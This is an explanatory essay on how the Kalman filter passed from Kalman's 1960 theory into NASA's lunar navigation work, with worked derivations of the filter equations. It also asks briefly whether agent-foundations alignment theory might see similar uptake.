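# How the Kalman filter and state-space control passed from theory into engineering, and whether alignment theory could do the same

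## Estimation before 1960, and why this case matters to alignment theory

The Kalman filter is a procedure that uses slightly inaccurate measurements to estimate where an object is and how it is moving. It combines each new measurement with a prediction from the laws of motion, and calculates how far off each estimate is likely to be. Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born engineer then at the Research Institute for Advanced Studies in Baltimore, published it in 1960. Within about two years, NASA engineers had tested it in a simulated flight around the Moon, and Apollo crews flew with it before the end of the decade. Aircraft and satellites still use later versions of it to navigate.

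Few mathematical theories reach engineering practice that fast. The speed makes the case interesting to AI alignment theorists, because some of them also hope to have the mathematics ready before engineers need it. Understanding what Kalman changed requires knowing what engineers could already do in 1959.

### A bus on a straight road

Suppose a bus drives along a straight road at a steady speed, and a phone on board reports the bus's position every ten seconds. Each report is off by about 20 metres, sometimes ahead of the bus and sometimes behind. Where is the bus now, and where will it be in ten seconds?

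The bus's position and speed make up its *state*, the smallest set of numbers that, with the laws of motion and any future inputs such as braking, determines what happens next. A coasting spacecraft needs six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. The phone's errors are *noise*. Nobody can predict any one of them, but their typical size is known and is usually measured by the *variance*, the average of the squared error. For errors of about 20 metres, the variance is about 400 square metres.

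*Covariance* measures how much two errors vary together. Suppose we estimate the speed by dividing the distance between the last two reports by ten seconds. If the latest report is too far ahead, that one mistake puts the estimated position too far ahead and makes the estimated speed too high. Greensite's *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* (1967), a manual written for NASA, defines covariance as the expected product of the two quantities' deviations from their averages. In this example the covariance is 40, while the variance of the position is 400 and that of the speed is 8. Engineers put these numbers in a square table called the *covariance matrix*, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else.

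In ten seconds, the error in the predicted position will be the current position error plus ten times the speed error. Its variance is therefore 400 + (100 × 8) + (2 × 10 × 40) = 2,000, which gives a typical error of about 45 metres. The last term, which contains the covariance of 40, is easy to forget. Without it, the variance would be 1,200 and the typical error about 35 metres, so the prediction would seem more accurate than it is.

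The bus is also a *linear* system. Its next position is its present position plus ten times its speed, so we get the new state by multiplying the old values by fixed numbers and adding. Doubling an error now doubles its later effect. A spacecraft's motion is not linear, because gravity weakens with the square of distance. But small departures from a roughly known path behave almost linearly, and astronomers had relied on that for a century and a half.

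### Least squares and the whole batch

Suppose the phone reports three positions, at 0, 170 and 310 metres, ten seconds apart. No single speed fits all three. The method of least squares picks the starting point and speed that minimise the sum of the squared *residuals*, which are the reported positions minus the predicted ones. Here it gives a start at 5 metres and a speed of 15.5 metres per second. The predicted positions are then 5, 160 and 315 metres, so the residuals are −5, 10 and −5 metres.

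The method of least squares came out of astronomy. According to Kailath (1974), in *A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory*, Carl Friedrich Gauss first used it in 1795, but Adrien-Marie Legendre published it first, in 1805. When Gauss published his own account in 1809, he infuriated Legendre by saying he had used it since 1795. *Fifty Years of Orbit Determination* (Vetter, 2007) recounts how Gauss had made his name by calculating the orbit of the asteroid Ceres in 1801. He reasoned that a few perfect observations would determine an orbit exactly, but because real observations contain errors, astronomers should collect more than the minimum and combine them well. Sorenson (1970), in *IEEE Spectrum*, found that this argument already contained most of the later theory, including the need for a good model of the motion and a rough initial orbit.

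In matrix form the method is short. Stack the measurements in a column z and the unknowns in a column x. Let H be the table of numbers that turns the unknowns into what the instruments would read if they were perfect, and let W hold a weight for each measurement, larger for the more precise ones. The least-squares estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀW z

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse. For the bus, each row of H holds a 1 and the time of the report, and with equal weights the formula gives the 5 and the 15.5.

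Estimating an orbit takes an extra step because the problem is not linear. *Linear Estimation and Related Topics* (Borchers, 1965), written at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes the standard routine, called differential correction. The analyst starts from an approximate orbit and computes what each tracking station should have seen. The residuals go into the formula above, with H now describing how small changes in the orbit would change each observation. The formula gives a correction to the orbit, and the analyst repeats the calculation from the corrected orbit. The Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory stopped when the size of the residuals changed by less than 1% between two successive rounds.

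These methods process all the observations at once. That is manageable on the ground, with a large computer and a day to spare, but difficult aboard a spacecraft. The computer has to store every sighting since departure and reprocess them all, possibly several times, whenever the navigator takes another. A subtler problem is that classical least squares estimates constants, such as the six numbers that define an undisturbed orbit. If a small random push alters the path halfway through the flight, the early sightings describe an orbit that the spacecraft has left, and the formula does not account for the change.

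Processing all the observations in one batch was more a habit than a necessity, at least when the quantities being estimated were constant. Kailath points out that Gauss had worked out how to revise a solution as observations arrived, to limit the labour of the Ceres calculations.

### Wiener's filter

The other main tool available in 1959 came from the Second World War. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, was working on anti-aircraft fire control, where the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Wiener treated the aircraft's path as a random signal obscured by noise, with the statistics of both known, and looked for the weighted sum of past measurements that would estimate the signal with the smallest average squared error. He had the solution in 1942, and it was openly published in 1949. Andrei Kolmogorov in the Soviet Union had solved a closely related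 prediction problem in 1941.

The best weights leave an error that is uncorrelated with every measurement used. If the error were correlated with one of them, changing that measurement's weight would reduce the error further. Requiring zero correlation gives one equation per measurement, so a thousand measurements give a thousand equations to solve for a thousand weights. Sorenson notes that solving them soon becomes impractical as the number grows, and that each added measurement requires solving them again.

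Wiener got round this with two assumptions. He took the record of measurements to stretch back for ever, and he took the signal and noise to be *stationary*, which means that their statistics do not change with time. The weight on a measurement then depends only on its age. For a signal in white noise (noise with no pattern from one instant to the next) of unit strength, the weights h must satisfy

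h(t) + ∫₀^∞ h(τ) K(t − τ) dτ = K(t), for all t > 0

Here h(t) is the weight on a measurement of age t, and K measures how strongly the signal at one moment resembles itself a given time later. This is the Wiener–Hopf equation. The condition at the end is there because a real filter has only past measurements, and it makes the equation harder to solve. If the filter could also use future measurements, the equation would have to hold for every t, and a Fourier transform would reduce it to ordinary algebra. Solving the restricted equation takes spectral factorisation, which splits the signal's frequency spectrum into two factors and keeps the one that corresponds to a filter working on past data alone.

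Wiener had electrical circuits in mind, and his book discusses how many sections a practical circuit should have. A circuit that runs continuously on a steady radio signal comes close to meeting his assumptions. A trip to the Moon is far from meeting them because it begins at a definite moment, the pull of the Earth and Moon changes along the way, and sightings come at irregular times.

During the 1950s several people extended the theory to finite records and changing statistics, mostly one special case at a time. In 1958 the information theorist Peter Elias wrote an editorial asking colleagues to stop writing versions of the same paper, which he gave a mock title about separating sinusoidally modulated triangular signals from randomly sampled noise. Kailath, who recounts this, writes that even the good results of the period were complicated, hard to update with new data, and hard to extend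 to several measured quantities at once. The last two faults became practical problems in the late 1950s, when tracking stations were collecting position and velocity data on every pass of the first satellites.

Accounts differ on how much engineers had used Wiener's theory by then. Greensite wrote in 1967 that engineering applications had been very limited until a few years earlier, and that the mathematics had kept most engineers from using the theory. Kailath credits Wiener with wide influence in engineering and cites applications, chiefly in radio modulation and in phase-locked loops, the circuits that keep a receiver in step with a signal. Both accounts can be right, because Greensite was writing about flight control, while the uses Kailath lists are in communications, where stationarity is a fair approximation.

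Another estimation method was available in 1959, though few people had looked at it. In a 1958 memorandum, Peter Swerling of the RAND Corporation described how to determine orbits recursively, by correcting the previous estimate with each new observation instead of starting over. Sorenson considered this method essentially the same as Kalman's, with a clumsier formula for the errors. Kailath says that one can extract Kalman's equations from Swerling's only with hindsight, because Swerling never explicitly treated the case Kalman did. Swerling's method was in print two years before Kalman's paper, but it did not become the standard one.

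### From paper to use

The *uptake* of a theory, its passage into practice, has four stages. First, the theory is published. Second, somebody simulates it on a real problem, with realistic numbers for the instruments and the errors. Third, people rely on it in operation, where a wrong answer has consequences. Fourth, it becomes routine, and an engineer can choose it without defending the choice. The dates for the Kalman filter are as follows.

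- March 1960: Kalman's paper appears in a journal of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, as Song (2016) relates in *Honoring a legacy algorithm*.
- 1962: NASA's Ames Research Center in California issues Smith, Schmidt and McGee's *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation of Position* (1962), which develops the method for a spacecraft flying around the Moon. A related Ames note, *Optimal filtering and linear prediction applied to midcourse navigation system* (1962), bears the date March 1962.
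- December 1968: Apollo 8 carries the first crew to the Moon, with a version of the filter in its onboard computer.

The fourth stage has no clear date. Greensite called the theory "virtually classical in a very short time" in 1967, so it had become standard among designers more than a year before it flew to the Moon with a crew on Apollo 8. Kailath described it in 1974 as widely used, above all in aerospace. But *Sequential Least-Squares Using Orthogonal Transformations*, a report on software for space navigation, describes a reluctance among some specialists to give up least squares for the Kalman filter, even after scientists had begun to want models with random disturbances. Uptake was quicker where the older methods failed outright than where they still more or less worked.

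### The question for alignment

*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of the research on it is experimental. People train models, test them, and try to correct what goes wrong. A smaller group of researchers works on *agent foundations*, seeking a mathematical account of goal-directed systems as a basis for alignment. They ask, for example, what it means for a machine to have a goal, and how a machine should reason about a world that contains it. Many of these questions are still too vague to answer, so part of the work is *deconfusion*, which means making a question clear enough to state and study without contradiction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, popularized the term in this field.

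Anyone doing such work has to wonder when, if ever, engineers will use it. The record of estimation theory before 1960 is not encouraging. The Wiener–Hopf equation first appeared in astrophysics in 1894, and Wiener based a filter on it almost fifty years later. Engineers who steered vehicles then made little use of that filter for most of another twenty years. Kalman addressed much the same problem as Wiener, finding the best estimate of a signal in noise, but engineers were using his solution to simulate a lunar flight about two years later. Something other than the subject must explain the faster adoption, perhaps the form of the theory, the computers of the day, the problem NASA faced, or the people who brought the idea from theory into engineering. Do the open problems of alignment share whatever made the difference?

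## How the Kalman filter works

Kalman and Bucy (1961), in *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*, wrote that the novelty of Kalman's 1960 paper, *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, lay in combining two well-known ideas. The first was to describe a system by its state and a rule for how that state changes from one moment to the next. The second was a geometric form of Wiener's condition that the error of the best estimate is uncorrelated with every measurement used. (Richard Bucy, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, had independently come to much the same conclusion.) Together, the two ideas give a procedure that takes measurements one at a time and never goes back to old ones.

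### Updating an average

A running average already works like this, and Hampton (1975), in *A Guided Tour of Kalman Filtering*, uses it to introduce the filter to engineers at a US Navy weapons laboratory. Suppose somebody measures a steady voltage with a noisy meter and gets 5, 7 and 6 volts, which average 6. A fourth reading comes in at 10. To update the average, it is enough to know that it was 6 and that three readings went into it:

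new average = 6 + ¼ × (10 − 6) = 7

Because the voltage is steady, 6 was also the best prediction of the fourth reading. The difference of 4 is therefore a residual, and the ¼ is the *gain*, the weight given to the residual when correcting the estimate. The gain is 1/5 at the fifth reading and 1/100 at the hundredth. Each new reading should get less weight than the last because the average becomes more reliable as readings accumulate, while the meter's accuracy stays the same.

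Kalman's filter also computes the new estimate as the old estimate plus a gain times a residual. It adds a way to find the right gain when the quantity changes between readings or when some readings are more accurate than others.

### Choosing the gain

Suppose earlier calculations put an object 100 metres away, with a variance of 4, so the typical error is 2 metres. An instrument now reads 103 metres, with a variance of 1. How far should the estimate move towards the reading? Call the gain K (it has nothing to do with the K in the Wiener–Hopf equation). The new estimate is

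100 + K × (103 − 100)

If K is 0, the estimate ignores the instrument, and if K is 1, it ignores everything known before. In between, the new error is (1 − K) times the old error, minus K times the instrument's error. The two errors have nothing to do with each other, so their variances simply add:

variance of the new estimate = 4(1 − K)² + K²

This is 4 when K is 0, 1 when K is 1, and 1.25 when K is ½. It is smallest where its derivative, −8(1 − K) + 2K, equals zero, which gives K = 0.8. The new estimate is then 100 + 0.8 × 3 = 102.4 metres, and its variance is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, smaller than that of either source alone. *Brief Tutorial on the Kalman Filter* (Podesta, 1994) derives the general gain for a single quantity in the same way, and checks that the second derivative is positive, so the result is a minimum. When the instrument measures the quantity directly, the gain is the variance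 of the old estimate divided by the sum of the two variances, here 4/(4 + 1).

Weighted least squares gives the same result. If we treat the old estimate as another measurement and weight each of the two by one over its variance, 100 gets a weight of ¼ and 103 gets a weight of 1. Their weighted average is (25 + 103)/1.25 = 102.4. With these weights, the variance of the average is one over the total weight, or 1/1.25 = 0.8.

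### The model and the equations

The general filter needs a model of how the state changes and how the instruments respond to it:

x_next = Φx + w

y = Hx + v

Here x is the column of numbers that make up the state, and Φ is the *transition matrix*, which turns the present state into the next one. For the bus on the straight road, with a report every ten seconds, the rows of Φ are (1, 10) and (0, 1), so the new position is the old position plus ten times the speed, and the speed stays the same. The column y holds what the instruments read at one moment. H turns the state into the readings perfect instruments would give, as it did in least squares. The phone on the bus reports only position, so its H is the single row (1, 0). The instruments' errors make up v, the measurement noise.

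The remaining term, w, is the *process noise*, which disturbs the state itself. Hampton's example is a radar following a vehicle that flies at a nominally constant velocity. Wind gusts and small irregularities in engine thrust change the velocity slightly, and Hampton treats the acceleration between radar scans as random, with an average of zero. An acceleration a that lasts T seconds changes the velocity by Ta and the position by T²a/2. With a scan every half second and a typical acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the random changes between scans have a variance of 1 in velocity and 1/16 in position, and a covariance of ¼ between them.

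Those three figures fill the covariance matrix of the process noise, which engineers call Q. The designer has to supply Q, along with a matching matrix R for the measurement noise and a starting estimate x̂ with its covariance matrix P. Hampton notes that the starting values are often educated guesses.

The filter then alternates between two steps. The *prediction* moves the estimate and its covariance forward in time, and a prime marks the predicted values:

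x̂′ = Φx̂

P′ = ΦPΦᵀ + Q

In the second equation, ΦPΦᵀ is the calculation that took the bus's position variance from 400 to 2,000 square metres. Adding Q allows for any random pushes in the meantime. A known push, such as an engine burn, goes straight into the predicted state.

The *correction* uses the new reading:

K = P′Hᵀ(HP′Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x̂ = x̂′ + K(y − Hx̂′)

P = (I − KH)P′

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Hx̂′ is the predicted reading, so y − Hx̂′ is the residual. The gain is now a matrix, with a row for each state variable and a column for each instrument reading. In its formula, the expression in brackets is the variance of the residual, which combines the uncertainty in the prediction with the uncertainty in the instrument. The factor in front of it, P′Hᵀ, is the covariance between the errors in the predicted state and the residual. The gain for each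 state variable is therefore a covariance divided by a variance. When the state is a single number and the instrument measures it directly, the gain is 4/(4 + 1), as before.

Hampton derives the matrix gain by the same minimisation as before. After a correction with any gain K, the error is (I − KH) times the prediction error, minus Kv. Its covariance is therefore

P = (I − KH)P′(I − KH)ᵀ + KRKᵀ

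The diagonal of P holds the variances of the separate state variables, and their sum is the total expected squared error. The derivative of that sum with respect to K is zero when

−2(I − KH)P′Hᵀ + 2KR = 0

Solving for K gives the formula above. Substituting this K into the long expression for P reduces it to (I − KH)P′. The short form is valid only for the best gain, unlike the long expression, which is valid for any gain.

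These are the equations as textbooks now print them. Kalman's 1960 version had no separate v, so an instrument's error had to be part of the state and be estimated with everything else. Smith and colleagues simplified this. When an instrument's error at one sighting was unrelated to its error at the next, there was no point in estimating it, so they left it out of the state and kept only its covariance, which made all the matrices smaller. They also split Kalman's single formula for the covariance into separate formulas for the passage of time and for the effect of an observation. The split suits a navigator who takes sightings at irregular times, because the computer can predict across a gap of any length and correct the estimate only when there is a new sighting.

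### How a position reading corrects a velocity

Suppose an object moves along a line for one second. At the start, its estimated position is 0 metres and its estimated velocity is 10 metres per second. Each estimate has a variance of 1, the two errors are uncorrelated, and there is no process noise.

The predicted position is 10 metres. Its variance is now 2, with 1 coming from the original position error and 1 from the error in velocity over one second of travel. The velocity's variance is still 1. The covariance between the position and velocity errors has risen from 0 to 1, because if the object is really moving faster than 10 metres per second, it has probably also gone farther than predicted.

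An instrument now measures only the position, with a variance of 1. The variance of the residual is 2 + 1 = 3. The position gain is the position's variance divided by that total, or 2/3. The velocity gain is the covariance divided by the same total, or 1/3. If the instrument reads 13 metres, the residual is 3 metres. The position estimate moves up by 2, to 12 metres, and the velocity estimate moves up by 1, to 11 metres per second.

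The original position error, the velocity error and the instrument error each contribute 1 to the residual's variance of 3, so the best guess is that each accounts for 1 of the 3 metres. The first two together put the object at 12 metres instead of 10. The velocity error added a metre of travel in one second, so the estimated velocity was 1 metre per second too low. The remaining metre is attributed to the instrument and is therefore left out of the new position estimate.

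If someone had dropped the covariance between position and velocity from the calculation to save effort, the velocity gain would have been 0/3, and no position reading would ever have corrected the velocity.

Hampton thinks the filter's most important property is this ability to recover a whole state from a single noisy reading per step. It depends on *observability*, which means that noise-free readings over some stretch of time would determine every part of the state. Position readings at two different times are enough, since they also determine the velocity. Velocity readings alone are not enough, however long they continue, because they can be used to work out how far a car has gone since noon but not where it was at noon.

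### Why the filter can discard old readings

Kalman's filter meets Wiener's zero-correlation condition by taking the measurements in turn, so it never has to solve for all their weights together.

Suppose the present error is uncorrelated with all the readings so far. One step later, the prediction error is Φ times the present error plus a fresh random push, which is unrelated to the earlier readings, so the prediction error is uncorrelated with them too. The residual is H times the prediction error plus a fresh instrument error, so it is also uncorrelated with the earlier readings. Adding any multiple of the residual to the estimate therefore keeps the error uncorrelated with those readings. The multiple that also makes the new error uncorrelated with the new residual is the covariance of the prediction error with the residual, divided by the residual's variance. This is the gain found earlier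 by minimising the squared error.

So the old readings can't improve a linear estimate any further, and the computer can discard them. For a spacecraft with six state variables, it keeps the six estimates and the 21 distinct numbers in their covariance matrix, however many sightings it has processed. The only matrix it has to invert has one row and one column for each quantity measured at one time. In the case Smith and colleagues worked out, with three angles per sighting, that matrix was three by three.

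The argument relies on each push and each instrument error being independent of the earlier ones. A telescope that always points slightly to the left violates this, because it repeats the same error at every sighting. Smith and colleagues pointed out that, given a suitable statistical description of such a constant error, one can add it to the state and estimate it along with the rest.

Process noise also determines how quickly old readings lose their influence. In the voltage example, if the voltage is steady, every reading ends up with the same weight in the average. If the voltage instead drifts at random, with a variance of ½ between readings, and the meter's variance is 1, the gain settles at ½ rather than shrinking towards zero. This is because the estimate's variance of ½ grows to 1 by the next reading, and 1/(1 + 1) is ½. The latest reading then gets half the weight, the one before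 it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. In the same way, when a random push moves the spacecraft off its earlier orbit, the filter gives sightings from before the push less and less weight as new ones arrive.

### Calculating the accuracy in advance

The equations for P and K contain only Φ, H, Q, R and the starting covariance, not the readings. Podesta notes that one can therefore compute the whole sequence of gains and variances before taking any measurements. In the example of the moving object, the next two readings, one second apart, change the figures as follows, whatever their values.

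| | Position variance | Velocity variance | Covariance | Gains used (position, velocity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| After the first reading | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| After the second reading | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| After the third reading | 5/8 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 5/8, 1/4 |

Three position readings cut the variance of the velocity to a sixth of its initial value, but the readings after the first barely improve the position estimate. A mission planner can calculate this before the flight. If the table showed that the velocity would still be too uncertain at the time of an engine burn, the planner could recompute the table with more readings or a better instrument. Smith and colleagues used the covariance equations in this way to calculate a navigation system's average performance without averaging over many simulated flights.

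Hampton ran the equations for the radar example with readings whose noise alternated between higher and lower. The gains rose for the less noisy readings, fell for the noisier ones, and soon settled into a repeating pattern. After the tenth reading Hampton held the noise constant, and the gains levelled off. With constant gains, the filter has the form of the *alpha-beta tracker*, a simpler device engineers had already developed to predict position and velocity.

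P does not depend on the readings, so it can't show that the model is wrong, even when the readings are absurd. It describes how accurate the filter would be if Q, R and the rest of the model were correct. When engineers linearise a nonlinear problem around the current estimate, Φ and H depend on the readings, so P can only be calculated approximately in advance.

### Wiener's filter as a special case

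Kalman's equations start at a definite moment from a stated P, and Φ, H, Q and R can change at every step, so they don't need the endless record or unchanging statistics that Wiener's do. If the statistics stay constant and the filter runs for long enough, it converges to Wiener's solution.

Kalman and Bucy showed this for continuous signals. Their main conclusion was that it is better not to attack the Wiener–Hopf equation directly. One should convert it into a differential equation for the error covariance, whose solution contains everything needed to build the filter. For a single signal that changes at the rate fx plus white noise of strength q, and that an instrument measures directly in white noise of strength r, the equation is

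dP/dt = 2fP + q − P²/r

The first term is the error's natural growth or decay, q is the uncertainty that new disturbances add, and P²/r is the uncertainty that the measurements remove. Once the filter settles, P stops changing, so the right-hand side is zero and the differential equation becomes a quadratic in P.

If f = −1, q = 3 and r = 1, the quadratic is P² + 2P − 3 = 0, and its positive solution is P = 1. The gain, P/r, is also 1, and the filter gives a measurement of age t the weight e^(−2t). These weights also satisfy Wiener's condition, the Wiener–Hopf equation. The signal's correlation with itself after a time t is 1.5e^(−t), and the integral in the equation comes to 1.5e^(−t) − e^(−2t). Adding the weight gives 1.5e^(−t), which equals the correlation. The quadratic has replaced the spectral factorisation, and with several state variables there are several such equations to solve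 together, but they are still algebraic. A computer can also follow the differential equation forward in time until it settles.

### The exact sense in which the filter is optimal

The Kalman filter is optimal in the sense that, under certain conditions, no linear estimator has a smaller expected squared error. A linear estimator adds up the measurements with fixed weights, plus perhaps a constant. The system must be linear, with Φ and H known. The process noise and the measurement noise must average zero, and each must be uncorrelated with its own past values, with the other noise and with the starting error. The filter must also be given the correct covariances of both noises and the correct mean and covariance of the starting state.

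That list contains only means and covariances, so the noise can have any distribution, as long as its mean and covariance are right. The belief that the noise must be *Gaussian*, with values that follow the bell curve, is common enough that *Kalman Linear Attention 1*, a recent tutorial for machine-learning researchers, includes a passage to correct it.

If the noise and the starting state are Gaussian, the filter's estimate is the average of the possible states, weighted by their probability given the readings. No estimator, linear or not, then has a smaller expected squared error. Kalman and Bucy add that the same estimate is also best for a wide range of other penalties. *Kalman Linear Attention 1* gives the absolute error and its fourth power as examples.

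The Kalman filter can do poorly when errors don't follow a bell curve. Suppose a meter is always off by exactly 1 volt, up or down with equal chances, so its errors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With no earlier information about the voltage, the Kalman filter takes the ordinary average of the readings, so readings of 9, 11 and 11 give 10.33. But anyone who knows how the meter behaves can see that the voltage is exactly 10, because only 10 is one volt from both 9 and 11. The midpoint of the highest and lowest readings is a nonlinear estimate, and here it easily beats the average, which is the best linear one.

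Smith and colleagues accepted the restriction to linear estimators because a computer aboard a spacecraft had to be as simple as possible, and a linear procedure was probably the simplest. They added that one could equally well assume Gaussian noise, in which case no nonlinear estimator would do better. Hampton goes further and calls the filter the best estimator, linear or nonlinear, even when the designer knows only the means and covariances. That is true in the sense that the filter gives the best guarantee that holds for every distribution with those means and covariances. The midpoint rule works only if the designer knows more than that about the meter.

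### Several criteria, one estimator

Squared error is a convenient measure, but it is not obvious why a navigator should prefer it to others. By 1963, designers of spacecraft estimators were using several criteria. Some chose the state that made the readings most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. Some minimised the volume of the *error ellipsoid*, the region around the estimate in which the true state probably lies. Others minimised a weighted average of squared errors, with weights on position and velocity that they thought suited the mission.

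In *Statistical Filtering of Space Navigation Measurements* (1963), the MIT engineers James Potter and Robert Stern compared these criteria and proved that they all lead to the same estimator when the problem is linear. The two considered a coasting spacecraft with six unknowns and more than enough measurements to determine them.

Potter and Stern's proof starts from maximum likelihood with Gaussian errors, which gives the weighted least-squares formula. Let F be the matrix by which that formula multiplies the measurements. Any rival linear estimator uses some other matrix, F + J. For both to give the right answer from perfect measurements, JH must be zero. Potter and Stern then showed that the covariance matrix of the rival's error equals that of F plus JUJᵀ, where U is the covariance matrix of the measurement errors. The extra term can't reduce the variance of the error in position, velocity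 or any linear combination of them, so the rival's error ellipsoid can't be smaller. This comparison with rival estimators doesn't need Gaussian errors, although the maximum-likelihood starting point does.

Potter and Stern showed that the estimator that is best for the whole state is also best for every part of it, at every time on the path. For example, if the mission is to pass through a certain point at a certain time, only the position on arrival matters. Other estimators may then do equally well, but none can do better, even if it is designed to ignore errors in velocity. Engineers who disagreed about the relative importance of position and velocity could therefore still agree on the filter.

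Potter and Stern also compared estimators that used knowledge from before the first measurement, such as the expected accuracy of the launch, with estimators that relied on measurements alone. The two kinds looked different on paper. They proved that using the earlier knowledge amounts to adding six fictitious measurements, one for each number in the state, to the real ones. The calculation with 100 and 103 metres likewise treated the old estimate as a measurement, with a weight of ¼.

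Their proof covers a batch of measurements and a path with no random pushes. The Kalman filter gives the same estimate under those conditions because it does the same weighted least squares one measurement at a time. All of this also assumes linearity, but a real spacecraft's motion is nonlinear, so Potter and Stern worked with small departures from a path computed beforehand.

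## The lunar navigation problem and its first solution at NASA Ames and MIT

In the spring of 1959, NASA formed a committee to coordinate its early plans for human spaceflight. The Moon was the obvious destination. Flying around it and returning directly looked easier than orbiting it, and landing looked hardest. That year Harry Goett asked Stanley Schmidt to work out how a crew could navigate on a flight around the Moon. Schmidt was chief of the dynamics analysis branch at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Goett was his former boss, according to SpaceRef's *Stanley Schmidt Former NASA Ames Aerospace Engineer Dies* (2015).

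A crew needs to navigate on the way because no launch is accurate enough to reach the Moon without course corrections. In a case that Smith and colleagues later simulated at Ames, the spacecraft began to coast 1.4 kilometres from its planned position, with a velocity error of 2 metres per second. Without a correction, it would have missed its planned point near the Moon by 4,528 kilometres. Over the 3.28 days of the outward trip, 2 metres per second adds up to less than 600 kilometres, and gravity accounts for most of the remaining miss. The Earth's gravity slows a spacecraft from about 11 kilometres per second to about 1 on the way. Because the spacecraft's total energy stays the same, an extra 2 metres per second in the direction of travel at the start becomes roughly 20 by then.

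The crew therefore has to estimate the spacecraft's position and velocity, predict its path, and fire the engine to correct it. Schmidt's son Greg told NASA that the group had no mathematical solution when it took on the problem, though parts of one existed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California was determining orbits on the ground with a batch method closely related to least squares. But a spacecraft's computer would have far less capacity, and the crew would want a new estimate after each sighting.

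### Kalman's visit

Kalman came to Ames in 1960 to present his paper. It is unclear who proposed the visit. In SpaceRef's account, Kalman "invited himself" after other electrical engineers had rejected the work. In the son's account to NASA, Schmidt already knew of Kalman's work and invited him to lecture. In both accounts, Schmidt then saw that the method could combine a crew's sightings. He also saw that Kalman had solved a linear problem, while the flight to the Moon was nonlinear. By the next summer the group had a working application.

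McGee and Schmidt (1985), in *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool*, describe this as the first publicly known application of the filter and call the events that led to it fortunate. The Ames group's main report is dated 20 November 1961, twenty months after Kalman's paper appeared. The group wrote it for the engineers who would design the system and did not attempt a sophisticated treatment of the theory.

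### The problem in six parts

Before anyone could use Kalman's equations to navigate to the Moon, somebody had to say what the matrices contained and what counted as a good answer. A full statement of this, a *specification*, has six parts: the state, its law of change, the measurements and their errors, the criterion of success, the limits on the available means, and a test before use. Smith and colleagues supplied all six.

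| Part | What the Ames group chose |
|---|---|
| State | Three numbers for position and three for velocity |
| Law of change | The gravity of a slightly flattened Earth, the Moon and the Sun, with no other forces |
| Measurements | Three angles per sighting: two for the direction of the Earth and one for its apparent size, each with a random error of known variance |
| Criterion | The smallest expected squared error |
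| Limits on means | All instruments and computing aboard, and engine burns that are short and far apart |
| Test | A digital simulation of a flight around the Moon |

The group could take the state variables and most of the equations of motion from physics, since astronomers had known the relevant forces for centuries. It simplified the problem by assuming that only gravity would affect the spacecraft's motion, so its equations had no process noise. Later engineers had to abandon that assumption.

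The best-developed rocket engines of the time had high thrust and were most efficient for small corrections when fired in brief, widely separated burns. Between burns the craft coasted, so the group could study estimation separately from steering. The group wanted the whole system aboard so that the crew would be safe if radio contact with the Earth failed. It left open whether this would be the main system or a backup.

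The group chose its measurements mainly for convenience. It picked a plausible set of three angles for the first hours of flight, when the Earth is close, rather than looking for the best ones, and assumed independent, identically distributed Gaussian errors in all three. It stated openly that it had not considered how anyone would build the instrument. It needed a definite set because the relation between position and angle is part of the filter, which could not be simulated without one. The choice did little harm, since a designer with a different instrument only has to change H and R.

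Smith and colleagues also chose the squared-error criterion partly for its mathematical convenience, which they called "persuasive". They conceded that one could argue about the criterion, but gave a practical reason for its general form. An error in the estimate makes the next engine burn wrong by a nearly proportional amount, which wastes fuel, so a smaller squared error means less waste.

The link to fuel is looser than this suggests, because the fuel for a small burn is proportional to the change in velocity, not to its square. The group had picked a criterion that was easy to work with, and the choice hardly affected the answer, because with Gaussian errors the same estimate is also best for many other penalties.

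### From straight lines to a curved path

The remaining difficulty was that Kalman's equations are linear and a spacecraft's motion is not. Smith and colleagues got around this in several steps.

They began with a *reference path*, a complete flight around the Moon computed before launch, and made the filter's state the difference between the real path and the reference path. When the difference is small, a straight-line approximation to gravity is very good. If a spacecraft is 1% farther from the Earth than planned, the Earth's pull is 1.97% weaker, and the approximation gives 2%. At 20% farther, the pull is 31% weaker, but the approximation gives 40%.

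With gravity treated this way, small deviations follow the linear equation

dx/dt = F(t)x

where x holds the six deviations and F holds the rates at which gravity changes with position along the path. F varies with time, as Kalman's theory allows, because the spacecraft keeps moving to places where gravity is different.

The filter also needs the transition matrix Φ from one sighting to the next. Φ has no simple formula on a path through the gravity of three bodies, so the computer calculates it numerically. It starts with a deviation of one unit in the first position coordinate and zero in everything else, and integrates the equation forward to the time of the next sighting. The resulting six numbers are the first column of Φ. Doing the same for each of the other five state variables gives the other columns. The computer runs all six calculations together and restarts them after each sighting.

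Smith and colleagues thought it simpler to compute Φ and H aboard the spacecraft. Engineers could in principle have computed them before launch, since the reference path was known, but a crew takes sightings at times nobody can fix in advance, and storing matrices for every possible interval would have been awkward. Computing them aboard also meant the computer could use the filter's current estimate of the path instead of the reference path. The estimate is on average closer to the real path, so the straight-line approximation has to cover only the error in the estimate, not the whole departure from the plan. This would be especially useful if the crew had to abort the mission and fly somewhere quite different, because the filter would still work as long as the estimate stayed reasonably good.

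The last change was to use straight lines only where they were unavoidable. The covariance calculation needs Φ and H, so it has to be linear. The estimate does not. The computer can carry it forward with the full equations of motion, and can calculate the predicted angles from exact geometry. If h(x̂′) stands for those angles, the correction becomes

x̂ = x̂′ + K(y − h(x̂′))

In Kalman's version, the predicted reading was Hx̂′. The formulas for K and P keep the form they had in the linear filter.

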